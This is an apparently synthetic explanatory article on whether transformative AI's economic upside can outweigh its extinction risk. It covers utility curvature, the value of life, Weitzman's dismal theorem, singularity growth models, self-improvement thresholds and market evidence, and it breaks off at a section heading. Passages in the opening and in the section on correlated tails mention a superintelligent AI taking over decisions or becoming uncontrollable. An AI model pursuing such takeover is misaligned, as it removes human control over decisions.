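# Can AI's possible benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe? The economics of two heavy tails

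## What does it mean for AI to have two heavy tails?

Economists usually judge a new technology by its likely effects, such as how much output it will add and whose jobs it will change. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has drawn a different kind of analysis because researchers take seriously some outcomes that are far outside ordinary experience. An AI that could do the work of scientists might multiply incomes many times over and end most disease, but it might also kill everyone. A society able to build such a system has to decide whether to do so before it knows which outcome it will get.

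Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe three views of "transformative AI", meaning machines that do every economically valuable task better than people can. Optimists expect explosive growth and a state of abundance that some writers call "cornucopia". Pessimists expect a superintelligent system to take over the world's main decisions, with human extinction as a likely result. A third group, which includes many economists, thinks both camps exaggerate hugely. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, describes a trade-off in which AI could raise living standards by more than electricity or the internet did, but could also be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He asks under what conditions people should continue developing it and when they should stop.

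### Thin tails and heavy tails

In a probability distribution over outcomes ranked from worst to best, the upper tail covers the extremely good outcomes and the lower tail covers the extremely bad ones. How much a tail matters depends on how fast the probabilities shrink as the outcomes become more extreme. In a thin tail they shrink exponentially or faster, as in the normal distribution (the bell curve). In a heavy tail, which many economists call a "fat" tail, they shrink more slowly, and rare extremes can dominate the average. The standard heavy tail is a power law, where the chance of exceeding a level x falls as x to the power minus alpha. Alpha is the tail index, and a lower alpha means a heavier tail.

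The difference is easy to underrate without numbers. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, fitted a thin-tailed and a heavy-tailed curve to the same two judgements about the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The judgements were a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C.

| Warming of at least | Power law (heavy tail) | Normal (thin tail) |
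|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 7 in 10 million |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 3 in 10 billion |

The two curves agree exactly at 3°C and 4.5°C, but at 10°C the heavy-tailed one gives a probability some 20,000 times as high as the thin-tailed one. The heavy-tailed curve is a power law with a tail index of about 3, so each doubling of the warming divides the probability by roughly eight. The thin-tailed curve is a normal distribution, whose probability falls by a larger factor with each doubling. Evidence about the middle of the range does little to settle which curve is right. Weitzman admitted that his exercise was little more than speculation, but he used it to show that a seemingly casual choice of curve can decide the answer.

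The word "heavy" means different things for AI's two tails. The upper tail fits the textbook sense fairly well. Incomes might double, grow tenfold, or go far beyond that, and growth forecasts differ enormously on how quickly the probability falls as the gains get larger. Extinction, by contrast, is a single outcome, so calling the lower tail heavy means claiming that its probability is too large to treat as zero.

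### From consumption to welfare

Economists use expected utility to weigh a vast gain against a vast loss. They give each outcome a utility, which is a number for how good it is, then multiply it by the outcome's probability and add up the results. A planner who follows this rule picks the option with the largest sum. Any sensible measure of welfare has to reflect that a thousand dollars does more for a poor person than for a rich one. If utility were simply money, large enough gains in the upper tail would justify almost any gamble.

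The usual formula has the name CRRA utility, for "constant relative risk aversion". In the form that Jones uses, a person who consumes c in a year has welfare of

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), when γ is not 1

u(c) = ū + log c, when γ is 1

The curvature, γ (gamma), sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When a person's consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar halves if gamma is 1 and falls to a quarter if gamma is 2. "Constant relative" means that a person's attitude to gaining or losing a given percentage of consumption is the same at every level of wealth. The constant ū moves the whole curve up or down.

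The curves for gamma of 1 and gamma of 2 look alike near today's incomes but diverge as consumption grows. Let consumption, c, equal 1 at the present American average. With gamma at 1, the logarithmic case, every doubling of consumption adds 0.69 to welfare, so the curve flattens but rises without limit. With gamma at 2, the first doubling adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125. All possible doublings together add 1, which brings welfare to a ceiling of ū. Even infinite consumption yields only finite welfare whenever gamma is above 1, while at 1 or below welfare has no ceiling.

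### What a year of life is worth

The constant ū doesn't affect a choice among futures in which everyone lives, because it adds the same amount to each of them. It matters when one of the outcomes is death. By convention, death counts as zero. Jones calls this a free normalisation, since any other number would work if the rest of the scale moved with it. The gap between living and dying is substantive, however, and ū sets it. Without ū, the formula at gamma of 2 would give every living person a negative score and so rank death above life.

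Economists estimate the gap from what people do. Workers accept slightly dangerous jobs for higher pay, and buyers pay extra for safer cars. If someone wants $1,000 to take on an additional 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, the implied "value of a statistical life" is $1,000 divided by 1/10,000, or $10 million. Jones starts from that figure, which is typical for the United States, and applies it to a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live. This gives about $250,000 for each year. Consumption per person is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. The symbol for this ratio is v, the value of a life-year, and its formula is

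v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c)

Here u′(c) is the welfare from one more unit of consumption. Dividing by u′(c) converts welfare into units of consumption, and dividing by c converts those units into years' worth of consumption. Setting v at 6 for today's average American makes the constant ū equal 6 when gamma is 1 and 7 when gamma is 2. The two curves are then as follows.

| Consumption (US average today = 1) | Welfare, gamma = 1 | Welfare, gamma = 2 |
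|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 10.6 | 6.99 |
| Without limit | No ceiling | 7.0 |

On the right-hand curve, a year of ordinary American life today is worth six units. Unlimited riches would add only one unit to that, while death would remove all six. On the middle curve, a hundredfold rise in consumption would add more than four. Most of the disagreement about AI's upper tail starts with the parameter that sets the curve's shape, which usually appears in studies of saving and insurance.

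The value of a life-year also rises as people grow richer, because each extra dollar adds less to their welfare, while a year of life adds at least as much as before. Doubling consumption raises v from 6 to 6.7 when gamma is 1, and from 6 to 13 when gamma is 2.

One should not rely too heavily on the calibration. With gamma at 2, the curve crosses zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Taken literally, this implies that anyone living on less would be better off dead, which is absurd. (With gamma at 1, it crosses zero at about $100.) The number 6 describes how fairly well-off people trade money against small risks to themselves. It is a much bigger assumption that it also describes what humanity should pay to avoid a risk to everyone at once.

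### The dismal theorem, and why emissions are different

The best-known argument about heavy tails and catastrophe concerns only the lower tail. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved that when people have only limited experience from which to judge a possible catastrophe, and there is no limit on how bad it could be, the expected loss can grow without bound, and so can the amount society should be willing to pay to avoid the catastrophe. He called this result the dismal theorem.

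The argument has two steps. First, uncertainty about how widely a quantity varies makes the tails of its forecast heavier. If the quantity follows a normal curve but the curve's width has to be estimated from past observations, a forecast that accounts for this uncertainty follows a Student-t distribution, whose tails are power laws for any finite number of observations. Second, CRRA utility makes each remaining unit of consumption enormously valuable as consumption falls towards zero. With a power-law tail, the harm from lower consumption therefore grows faster than its probability shrinks.

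Putting a floor under the worst case, for example by counting death as zero, removes the infinity. Weitzman did not ask anyone to take the infinity literally, but he worried that the answer then depends on where the floor lies. In one of his examples, gamma is 2, the chance of a life-ending catastrophe is 0.5%, and avoiding catastrophe is worth 1,000 times a person's consumption, on the same scale as the value of a statistical life. Society should then be willing to give up about 83% of its consumption to escape the risk. With 100 instead of 1,000, the same formula gives about a third. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth for a whole civilisation.

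Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of probability distributions, but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. This objection applies more to the theorem's infinite result than to the calculation's sensitivity to its assumptions. Even where the strict theorem fails, a calculation whose answer can change from a third to 83% depending on a guess is a poor guide to policy.

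Weitzman could build the argument around the bad tail because the gain from burning fossil fuel, cheaper energy, is modest. A working group of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate-science body, estimated that holding warming to 2°C or below would leave world output in 2050 "just a few percentage points lower" than under current policies, before counting any benefit from avoided damage (quoted in Euronews, 2022). The panel expected world output at least to double between 2020 and 2050, according to Zero Carbon Analytics' *IPCC AR6 WGIII Investing in a net zero economy* (2022), which adds that the effect of limiting warming varies widely between regions. Nobody expects a high-emission path to transform the economy or cure cancer. If the climate turns out to be remarkably tolerant of carbon dioxide, growth continues much as it would have done anyway. Weitzman's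 mathematics also limits the upside, since he gives welfare an upper bound and measures every outcome by how far it falls short of that bound.

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" as a danger alongside asteroids, pandemics and nuclear proliferation. He found climate change more worrying, though he conceded that this might be little more than raw intuition. If AI is treated only as a danger, it has only a lower tail, and the dismal theorem implies restraint. But a society that holds back from AI may give up far more than a few percentage points of output. The Student-t curve in the first step of Weitzman's argument has two sides, so ignorance about what AI can do makes extremely good outcomes more likely as well as extremely bad ones. There is also no obvious equivalent of "growth continues as before" to cap the benefit.

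### Two tails from one cause

Jones argues that we can't estimate AI's promise and its danger separately and subtract one from the other, because the two are correlated. The world in which AI brings profound gains in living standards is also the one in which it seems most likely to threaten human survival. A system that can out-think every scientist could find cures and new sources of energy, but the same ability would make it hard to control if its goals differed from ours. A system too weak to take over would probably also be too weak to transform the economy. This argument is based on reasoning about capability, not on measurement, and Jones was tentative about it in *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article that the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research republished from the university's business school: "Maybe those two things go together." The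 link is also looser than it may sound, because, as Growiec and Prettner point out, AI could do great harm through accidents or malicious users without taking over.

Still, the correlation changes the calculation. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI has a 1-in-10 chance of being transformative and, if it is, a 1-in-5 chance of killing everyone. The overall risk of extinction is then 2%, but comparing that figure with the prospect of boundless wealth would be misleading, because the wealth arrives in only 8% of cases. In the other 90%, AI is an ordinary technology and adds little to either side of the comparison. The decision therefore depends on the transformative case, where the odds are 1 in 5 for extinction and 4 in 5 for wealth. Those odds stay the same however likely transformative AI is.

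So the choice comes down to a short inequality. Write W₀ for the welfare that people can expect without transformative AI, W₁ for their welfare if it arrives and goes well, and δ for the chance that it ends in extinction, which counts as zero. Going ahead has the higher expected welfare when

(1 − δ) · W₁ > W₀

The largest δ that satisfies this is the extinction cutoff, the greatest one-time risk that such a planner would accept. It depends entirely on how much better W₁ is than W₀. Could AI do enough good to make up for a real chance of human extinction, and what would one have to believe about welfare, longer lives and future people to think so?

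## How heavy is the upper tail of AI's economic benefits?

If AI goes well, the gain depends on how rich people eventually become. Most forecasts are of yearly growth, though, and modest differences in growth compound into enormous differences in income. After 50 years at 2% a year, income is 2.7 times its starting level. At 10% a year it is 117 times, and at 30% about 500,000 times.

### From growth rates to income tails

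If income multiplies by a factor X over some period, the logarithm of X is the sum of each year's log growth. A forecaster who is unsure about many separate influences on growth might describe that sum with a normal curve, in which case X follows a lognormal distribution. The upper tail of a lognormal is heavy, meaning it shrinks more slowly than exponentially, but it is lighter than any power law, and the distribution's average is always finite.

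Things change if the chance of very high total growth shrinks only exponentially. Suppose the chance of log growth above s falls in proportion to e^(−αs). Income passes the multiple x exactly when log growth passes log x, so putting log x in place of s gives

P(X > x) ∝ e^(−α · log x) = x^(−α)

The distribution of income is a power law with tail index alpha, so its tail is heavy even though the tail of growth is thin.

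Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI will at least double incomes by some date, and a 10% chance that it will multiply them at least tenfold. Both kinds of curve can fit these invented numbers exactly, and the power law that fits them has an index of 1.

| Income multiplied by at least | Lognormal | Power law (alpha = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.09% | 1% |
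| 1,000 | 4 in 10 million | 0.1% |

The average multiple is 4.4 on the lognormal curve. On the power law it is infinite, because each further tenfold range of income adds 2.3 to the average and there are infinitely many such ranges. A power law has an infinite average whenever alpha is 1 or less.

A boom of uncertain length can produce an exponential tail in growth. Suppose log income rises by g a year during the boom, which has a constant chance h of ending in any given year. The chance that the boom lasts longer than t years is e^(−ht), and by then income has multiplied by e^(gt). Income therefore follows a power law with alpha equal to h/g, so the tail is heavier when growth is faster or the boom is likely to last longer. If g is 0.2, the average is infinite when h is 0.1 (alpha is 0.5) but finite when h is 0.4 (alpha is 2).

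### The singularity equation

Compounding at a fixed rate never produces infinite income in a finite time. For a singularity, the growth rate itself has to rise as technology improves. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation common in recent models, in which A is the level of technology or of AI capability and k is a constant:

dA/dt = k · A^r

When r is 1, this is ordinary exponential growth. When r is above 1, A becomes infinite at a definite date.

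Suppose technology, A, starts at 1 and initially grows at 2% a year, and that its growth rate is proportional to its level, so it grows at 4% once it has doubled. The equation is dA/dt = 0.02 · A², so r is 2. A small rise dA takes dA/(0.02 · A²) years, and adding up these times from A = 1 to infinity gives 1/0.02, or 50 years. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next takes 12.5, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. After 49 years technology is at 50 times its starting level, and it grows from there to infinity in the final year.

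The date of the singularity depends heavily on r. With the same 2% start, it is 100 years away if r is 1.5 and 500 years away if r is 1.1, and it never happens if r is exactly 1.

Uncertainty about the date of the singularity is enough to create a power law. In the example with r at 2, technology after 30 years exceeds ten times its starting level only if the singularity is then less than 3.3 years away, and a hundred times only if it is less than about 0.3 years away. This limit shrinks roughly tenfold for each tenfold rise in the level. If a forecaster considers all dates around then about equally likely, their forecast of the level of technology has a power-law tail with an index of 1, plus some probability that the singularity has already happened.

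Few, if any, researchers expect the infinity to be real. Growiec and Prettner rule out a strict singularity as physically impossible. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes in one, and he treats the equation as a description that may fit for a while and then break down. He lists several limits that AI might hit, including those of silicon chips, the supply of training data and the energy of a single star.

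Ord also points to a limit that smooth equations leave out. An AI system improves its successor in separate rounds of designing, training and testing, and each round takes time. A finite number of rounds, each with a finite gain, can't add up to infinity. A singularity would therefore require infinitely many rounds in a finite time, which is possible only if the rounds shrink towards zero length quickly enough. If the first round took two years, the second one year, the third half a year and so on, infinitely many would fit into four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real rounds could become arbitrarily short. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up until the rounds reached some minimum length, continue for a time as a very fast exponential, and then flatten out near a ceiling.

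A ceiling makes the average finite, but not necessarily small or easy to estimate. If future income follows a power law with an index of 1, starting at today's income and capped at 1,000 times that, the average is 7.9 times today's income. Raising the cap to a million times today's income lifts the average only to 14.8. With an index of 0.5, though, the same change raises the average from 62 to about 2,000. Weitzman's floor under the worst case has a similar problem, in that the limit removes the infinity but the answer may then depend on where the limit is, which nobody knows.

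### The range of estimates

The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate is at the cautious end. Using a task-by-task calculation, he concluded that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) contrasts his calculation with the industry's forecasts. Company executives expect changes of a similar size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Yotzov and colleagues of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

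At the other end, Growiec and Prettner think output growth could rise towards 20% to 30% a year. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI and growth, took the possibility of 30% growth seriously in a 2021 study. According to *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), he gave a more than 30% chance that human-level AI would arrive in time for growth to reach that rate by 2100. This is the probability that the AI arrives in time, not that growth reaches 30%.

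| Source | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Productivity up about 0.7 points over ten years | Effects of AI on individual tasks |
| Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues | Output up 0.8% over the next three years | Firms' own expectations |
| Wachter and Wachter | Output up 5% to 58% by 2030 | Investment by technology firms, plus assumed further booms |
| Growiec and Prettner | Growth of 20% to 30% a year | Compute and robots in place of labour |
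| Davidson | Growth of 30% a year possible by 2100 | New ideas that yield more AI, and so more ideas |

Ten years at Growiec and Prettner's rates would multiply output by 6 to 14, while Acemoglu's figure would multiply it by 1.007. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, attributes the gap to different assumptions, such as how many tasks AI can take over, how easily the tasks it can't take over hold back the others, and whether AI speeds up innovation.

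The argument for explosive growth starts from the fact that an economy can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers, but it can buy more computers. Doubling workers and machines doubles output at a given level of knowledge, and new ideas, which any number of people can use at once, raise it further. Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), show that such increasing returns generally lead to explosive growth once an economy can add labour by reinvesting its output. They find that growth could explode even in some models without increasing returns. They also accept that anyone who attributes growth mainly to institutions should be less confident that a larger workforce, human or artificial, would have this effect.

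Growiec and Prettner get their 20% to 30% growth without a singularity. Their argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily machines can replace labour. If it is 1 or less, accumulating machines can't sustain growth unless technology keeps making workers more productive. Above some threshold greater than 1, accumulating machines is enough to sustain growth, even if they aren't perfect substitutes for people. Growth then approaches the rate at which the stock of computing power expands. Growiec and Prettner take that rate from Moore's law, the long-run trend in computing, and assume that shortages of energy and other hardware won't limit it.

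### When AI speeds up AI research

Whether growth would also keep accelerating depends largely on research. In a standard model that Jones published in 1995, the flow of new ideas is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ their productivity. The parameter λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, while β is positive and allows for ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, progress slows down. Ord explains how Davidson and co-authors changed this result in a 2026 paper. If AI does the research, the number of researchers is the amount of compute multiplied by the AI's efficiency, A, which research improves. Replacing L with compute times A turns the exponent on A into 1 + λ − β, which is the r of the singularity equation. With compute held fixed, growth heads for a singularity if λ is larger than β,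 that is, if the benefit of extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to put numbers on a similar condition. They ask whether AI progress could go on accelerating without any growth in human labour or in computing power, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. In their simplest calculation, three numbers multiplied together must exceed 1:

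- the return to research, which they put at 1 because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research inputs have also tripled
- the increase in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models
- the gain in index points from a proportional improvement in algorithms, which they put at about 6.5

For the loop to sustain itself, the unknown middle number must be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point. The estimate of this number relies on Anthropic's engineers, who reported that the company's Claude models made them four times as productive. The index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when the productivity gain was close to zero, so the gain works out at about 9% per point. On these figures, the whole product is a little under 0.6, well below the 1 needed for the loop to sustain itself.

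Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, so the true figure for the period would be lower still. But it is an average over about a year and a half, and they believe the effect has been getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation also leaves out the money that better AI earns, which pays for more chips. Davidson and co-authors include such loops by tracing how growth in each input, such as algorithms, data or training compute, speeds up growth in the others. Loops too weak to sustain an acceleration separately may do so together.

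Growth that crosses the threshold could later fall back below it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows the idea of a reproduction number from epidemiology, with progress amplifying itself only as long as the feedback is stronger than the rate at which further research becomes harder. Raising the basic productivity of research can speed up progress without pushing it over the threshold, so fast progress in AI isn't enough to show that runaway growth has begun.

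*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways AI can help with AI research. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can perform, and efficiency is how much research it does on those tasks per unit of compute. The distinction matters for the tail because capability can't exceed 100%. Once AI can do all the research, any further acceleration has to come from efficiency or more compute.

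Better AI also does not necessarily raise incomes to the same degree. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate, at least in the near term, in "narrow" skills whose results a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, than in the broad skills that most of the economy needs. Ord notes that if an AI system stops making errors, the average time between its failures becomes infinite, but its reliability has only reached 100%. An index of AI capability could likewise rise sharply without a similar rise in incomes.

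### Weak links

The main argument for modest gains is that some tasks, which economists call bottlenecks or weak links, will hold back the others. A factory with unlimited free software still needs parts, electricity and permits. In a 2026 paper that Ruan summarises, Jones contrasts a future of explosive growth with one in which bottlenecks limit growth.

Suppose tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of one-half, and AI makes some of them unlimited and free. If those tasks previously made up a share s of costs, total output rises to 1/(1 − s) times its old level. If s is 10%, output rises by only 11%. If s is 50%, output doubles. For output to rise tenfold, s must be 90%, and for it to rise a hundredfold, s must be 99%.

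The same arithmetic applies inside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary computing processes, only one of which AI can improve. As the cost of that process falls towards zero, the other comes to make up most of the total cost, and the acceleration stalls after what they call a growth spurt.

Weak links are a good reason to expect a smaller gain in the typical case, but a weaker reason to expect a thin upper tail. Suppose a forecaster thinks that s, the share of tasks AI will eventually take over, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100%. Output exceeds x times its old level when the remaining share is below 1/x, which has probability 1/x. This is the power law from the table of invented forecasts, with its infinite average. To avoid this result, the forecaster needs a reason to think that some bottlenecks will definitely remain. Land, energy and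 people's wish to deal with other people are reasonable candidates, and even a remaining share of 1% would cap the gain at a hundredfold.

### The supply of ideas

Faster research is worth more if much better ideas are left to find. In a 1997 model by the economist Samuel Kortum, research resembles drawing from a distribution of ideas, and producers use the best one found so far. If the quality of ideas has a power-law tail with index α, the best of N draws is typically about N^(1/α). With an index of 3, a thousand times as many draws make the best idea ten times as good. The chance that the best idea exceeds a high level x is about N · x^(−α), so technology has the same tail index as the ideas.

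If the quality of ideas has an exponential tail, the best of N draws has a quality of about log N. Multiplying the number of draws by a thousand then adds 6.9 to the quality of the best idea, however many draws came before, and a result far above the typical one is very unlikely. An AI that did the work of a thousand times as many scientists would therefore be far less valuable than if the tail were heavier.

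It is hard to tell from past growth whether the tail of ideas is heavy or thin. Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023) treats ideas as recipes that combine existing ingredients, so n ingredients allow 2^n possible combinations. When the tail is thin, the best recipe improves in proportion to the logarithm of the number of combinations searched. The logarithm of 2^n is 0.69 · n, so searching all of them improves the best recipe in proportion to n. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, so does technology. The steady growth of the past century is therefore consistent with a heavy tail and a growing number of researchers, but also with a thin tail and a growing stock of ingredients.

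### What market prices reveal

Investors have money at stake, so their beliefs about AI might show up in prices. The obvious place to look is the real interest rate, the rate after inflation. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. In the simplest model, the real interest rate is

ρ + γ · g + h

where ρ is people's impatience, g is expected growth in consumption and h is the yearly chance of extinction. The economists Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning to argue that an expected boom and an expected doom would both raise real interest rates. With gamma at 1, a rise of three percentage points could mean that investors expect growth to be three points faster, or that they see a 3% yearly risk of extinction. Interest rates can't separate the two tails.

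The formula also assumes that investors know how fast growth will be, and Wachter and Wachter show how much this assumption matters. They begin with investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025 and is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026. If this spending is rational, the firms must expect AI to become more productive. In the model, the capital a firm wants is proportional to its productivity. The five firms started with about $620 billion of capital and will have invested about $2,450 billion between 2024 and 2027, which makes sense if productivity in the AI sector has jumped to about 2.7 times its earlier level.

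Wachter and Wachter then add two years, each with a 50% chance of another boom of the same size. With no further boom, output by 2030 would be about 5% higher than it would otherwise have been. With one, it would be 20% higher, and with two, 58% higher. They call the two-boom case the singularity scenario, though output remains finite. Some industry leaders expect more. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" envisioned by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would take roughly one more boom than that scenario allows.

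In the model, the yearly chance of a boom after 2030 is 4%, a figure inferred from share prices. In the limiting case where AI makes up the whole economy, these booms add about 3.7 points to expected yearly consumption growth. With gamma at 3, the simple formula would turn that into a rise of some 11 points in the safe interest rate. In the model the rate rises by only half a point, because investors facing such uncertain growth also save as a precaution. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by about three points. A low interest rate is therefore weak evidence against a heavy upper tail.

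This method reveals only what managers believe, and managers may be caught up in a bubble or may each expect to win a race that only one firm can win. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge both possibilities. They chose the 50% probability to represent maximum uncertainty, not as an estimate. Their model also excludes human extinction.

Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, suggests that AI shares might be expensive because investors fear that AI will take away their income and buy the shares as partial insurance. High prices could then reflect this fear as much as optimism about AI's benefits. In the main example, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical investor's share of it, leaving that investor 25% poorer. AI shares pay off in that event, and a 1% chance of it each year is enough to make them about twice as expensive, relative to their dividends, as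 other shares.

Chen's investors insure against losing their place in a richer economy. Extinction is a separate event in the model, and a higher chance of it narrows the price gap between AI shares and others, because nobody would be left to collect the dividends. The paper also calls for some caution because AI agents wrote all of it except a preface by Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board. In the preface, Chen admits to minor mathematical errors, including in the treatment of consumption after extinction, and says that one proposition is incorrect as written. The insurance argument, which builds on earlier work by Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, doesn't depend on that proposition.

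### Disagreement is not a power law

The wide range of estimates, from 0.7% in a decade to 30% a year, doesn't imply that the upper tail is a power law. Suppose someone gives equal weight to three forecasts, in which growth is 2%, 10% or 25% a year for the next 25 years. Income then multiplies by 1.6, 11 or 265, and the average is 92. The most optimistic forecast accounts for nearly all of this average, much as extreme outcomes would with a heavy tail. But this distribution gives no probability to anything above 265. To justify a power law, we would need a reason to think that the probabilities keep falling slowly beyond the highest forecast anyone has made.

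Expert surveys could help if they covered the whole range of possible incomes, including the 95th or 99th percentile, but the best-known ones cover the timing of AI progress instead. The 2,778 AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues, whom Wachter and Wachter cite, put the chance that machines would outperform people at every task at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Uncertainty about timing does make income uncertain. If growth jumped to 25% a year on arrival, income in 2060 would be about 18 times its level at the start of the boom with the later date, and nearly 1,600 times with the earlier one. But the boom can't start before today, so for any given growth rate and horizon, there is a firm limit to how much an earlier start could raise income.

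Wachter and Wachter report percentiles for output itself, from simulations of their model rather than a survey. If no further boom arrives by 2030, AI adds 30% to output by 2050 on average, with a 10th to 90th percentile range of 5% to 58%. After two further booms by 2030, the average is 231% and the range is 58% to 440%. Both distributions are skewed towards high values, but neither has a power-law tail. Over the 20 years after 2030, at least one boom is 2.9 times as likely as at least two, at least two are 4.3 times as likely as at least three, and at least three are 5.9 times as likely as at least four. Each boom multiplies the AI sector's productivity by 2.7, so under a power law these ratios would approach a constant instead of rising.

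Watching AI progress for a few more years may not settle the question. As Ord points out, no finite stretch of growth can show whether a process is heading for a singularity, because that depends on what happens at levels it has not yet reached. The economic record has the same limitation. The fastest growth episode that Wachter and Wachter list is Japan's between 1945 and 1970, when income per person rose tenfold, or a little under 10% a year, and Japan could adopt technology already in use elsewhere. Their list has no episode of sustained growth at 20% or 30% a year that could be used to estimate alpha.

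## What happens to expected welfare when both tails are heavy?

We can't tell from past data how heavy the tails of AI's effects are, so a forecaster has to allow for being wrong about how widely the outcomes could vary. Under the CRRA formula, this uncertainty can make expected welfare infinitely good or infinitely bad, depending on gamma.

### Estimating the spread from limited data

Let Y be the natural logarithm of future consumption, measured as a multiple of today's level, so that consumption is e^Y and Y is zero if consumption doesn't change. Suppose Y follows a normal distribution, and the forecaster knows its mean μ but not its standard deviation s, and has n past observations from the same distribution. Weitzman derives the forecast in three steps.

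1. Before looking at the data, the forecaster gives each possible value of s a weight proportional to s^(−k). A larger k expresses a stronger belief that s is small, and the usual neutral choice is k = 1.
2. The forecaster multiplies each weight by the probability of the actual observations under that value of s. This probability is proportional to s^(−n) · e^(−nV/2s²), where V is the observations' average squared distance from μ.
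3. The forecast is the average of the normal curves for all possible values of s, using these weights.

In symbols, the forecast is

f(y) ∝ ∫ (1/s) · e^(−(y−μ)²/2s²) · s^(−(n+k)) · e^(−nV/2s²) ds ∝ [1 + (y − μ)²/(nV)]^(−(n+k)/2)

This is the Student-t distribution, and with k = 1 it has n "degrees of freedom". Some of the normal curves in the average are very wide, and although they have little weight, they supply nearly all the probability far from the centre. The distribution is symmetric about its mean. With ten observations, the chances of landing at least a given distance below the mean are as follows.

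| Distance from the mean, in estimated standard deviations | Normal (spread known) | Student-t (spread estimated from 10 observations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 3 in 100,000 | 0.13% |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | 7 in 100,000 |
| 10 | 8 in a trillion trillion | 8 in 10 million |

These tails are much heavier than a power law for income, because a power law for income means an exponential tail in log income, and here log income itself has a power-law tail. Far enough out, the chance of consumption exceeding x falls as 1/(log x)^10. Going from a millionfold to a trillionfold gain doubles the logarithm, so it divides the probability by roughly a thousand. A power law for income with an index of 1 would divide it by a million. More observations make the Student-t's tails thinner, but no finite number makes them exponential.

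### Gamma decides the sign

When gamma isn't 1, putting e^Y into the CRRA formula gives welfare of

ū + e^((1−γ)Y) / (1 − γ)

Expected welfare therefore depends on the average of e^((1−γ)Y). Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues (2012) explain in *On the stability of the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility* that this average has no finite value when Y follows a Student-t distribution and γ differs from 1, a result they attribute to the economist John Geweke. In *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001), Geweke showed that small changes in the assumed distribution or in prior beliefs can determine whether expected utility exists. Weitzman applied the same mechanism to share prices in *Subjective Expectations and Asset-Return Puzzles* (2007), before applying it to the climate.

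If γ is above 1, e^((1−γ)Y) grows exponentially as log consumption, Y, falls. The probability of such low consumption shrinks only as a power of |Y|, too slowly to offset that growth, so the term's expected value is infinite. Dividing it by 1 − γ, which is negative, makes expected welfare minus infinity. Good outcomes can't compensate, because welfare never rises above ū.

With gamma below 1, the exponential grows as people become richer instead, and expected welfare is plus infinity. The lower tail can't offset this because welfare in the formula never falls below ū. If gamma is 0.5 and a life-year is worth six years' consumption, ū is 4. A person with zero consumption would then have two-thirds of the welfare of an average American today, which suggests that the formula can't be right at very low consumption.

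Logarithmic utility, where gamma is 1, is the exception. Welfare is then ū + Y, which has no limit in either direction but grows slowly enough in both that expected welfare is finite and equals ū + μ, provided the distribution has a mean. When k is 1, this requires at least two observations. With only one, the expected gains and losses are both infinite, so their sum is undefined.

Two planners with the same data could therefore reach opposite conclusions. One with gamma at 1.01 would find the future infinitely bad, and one with gamma at 0.99 would find it infinitely good. More evidence about AI would not resolve their disagreement, since they already agree about the probabilities. Probably no one could measure gamma precisely enough to say which planner is right.

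### Why the dismal theorem could leave out good news

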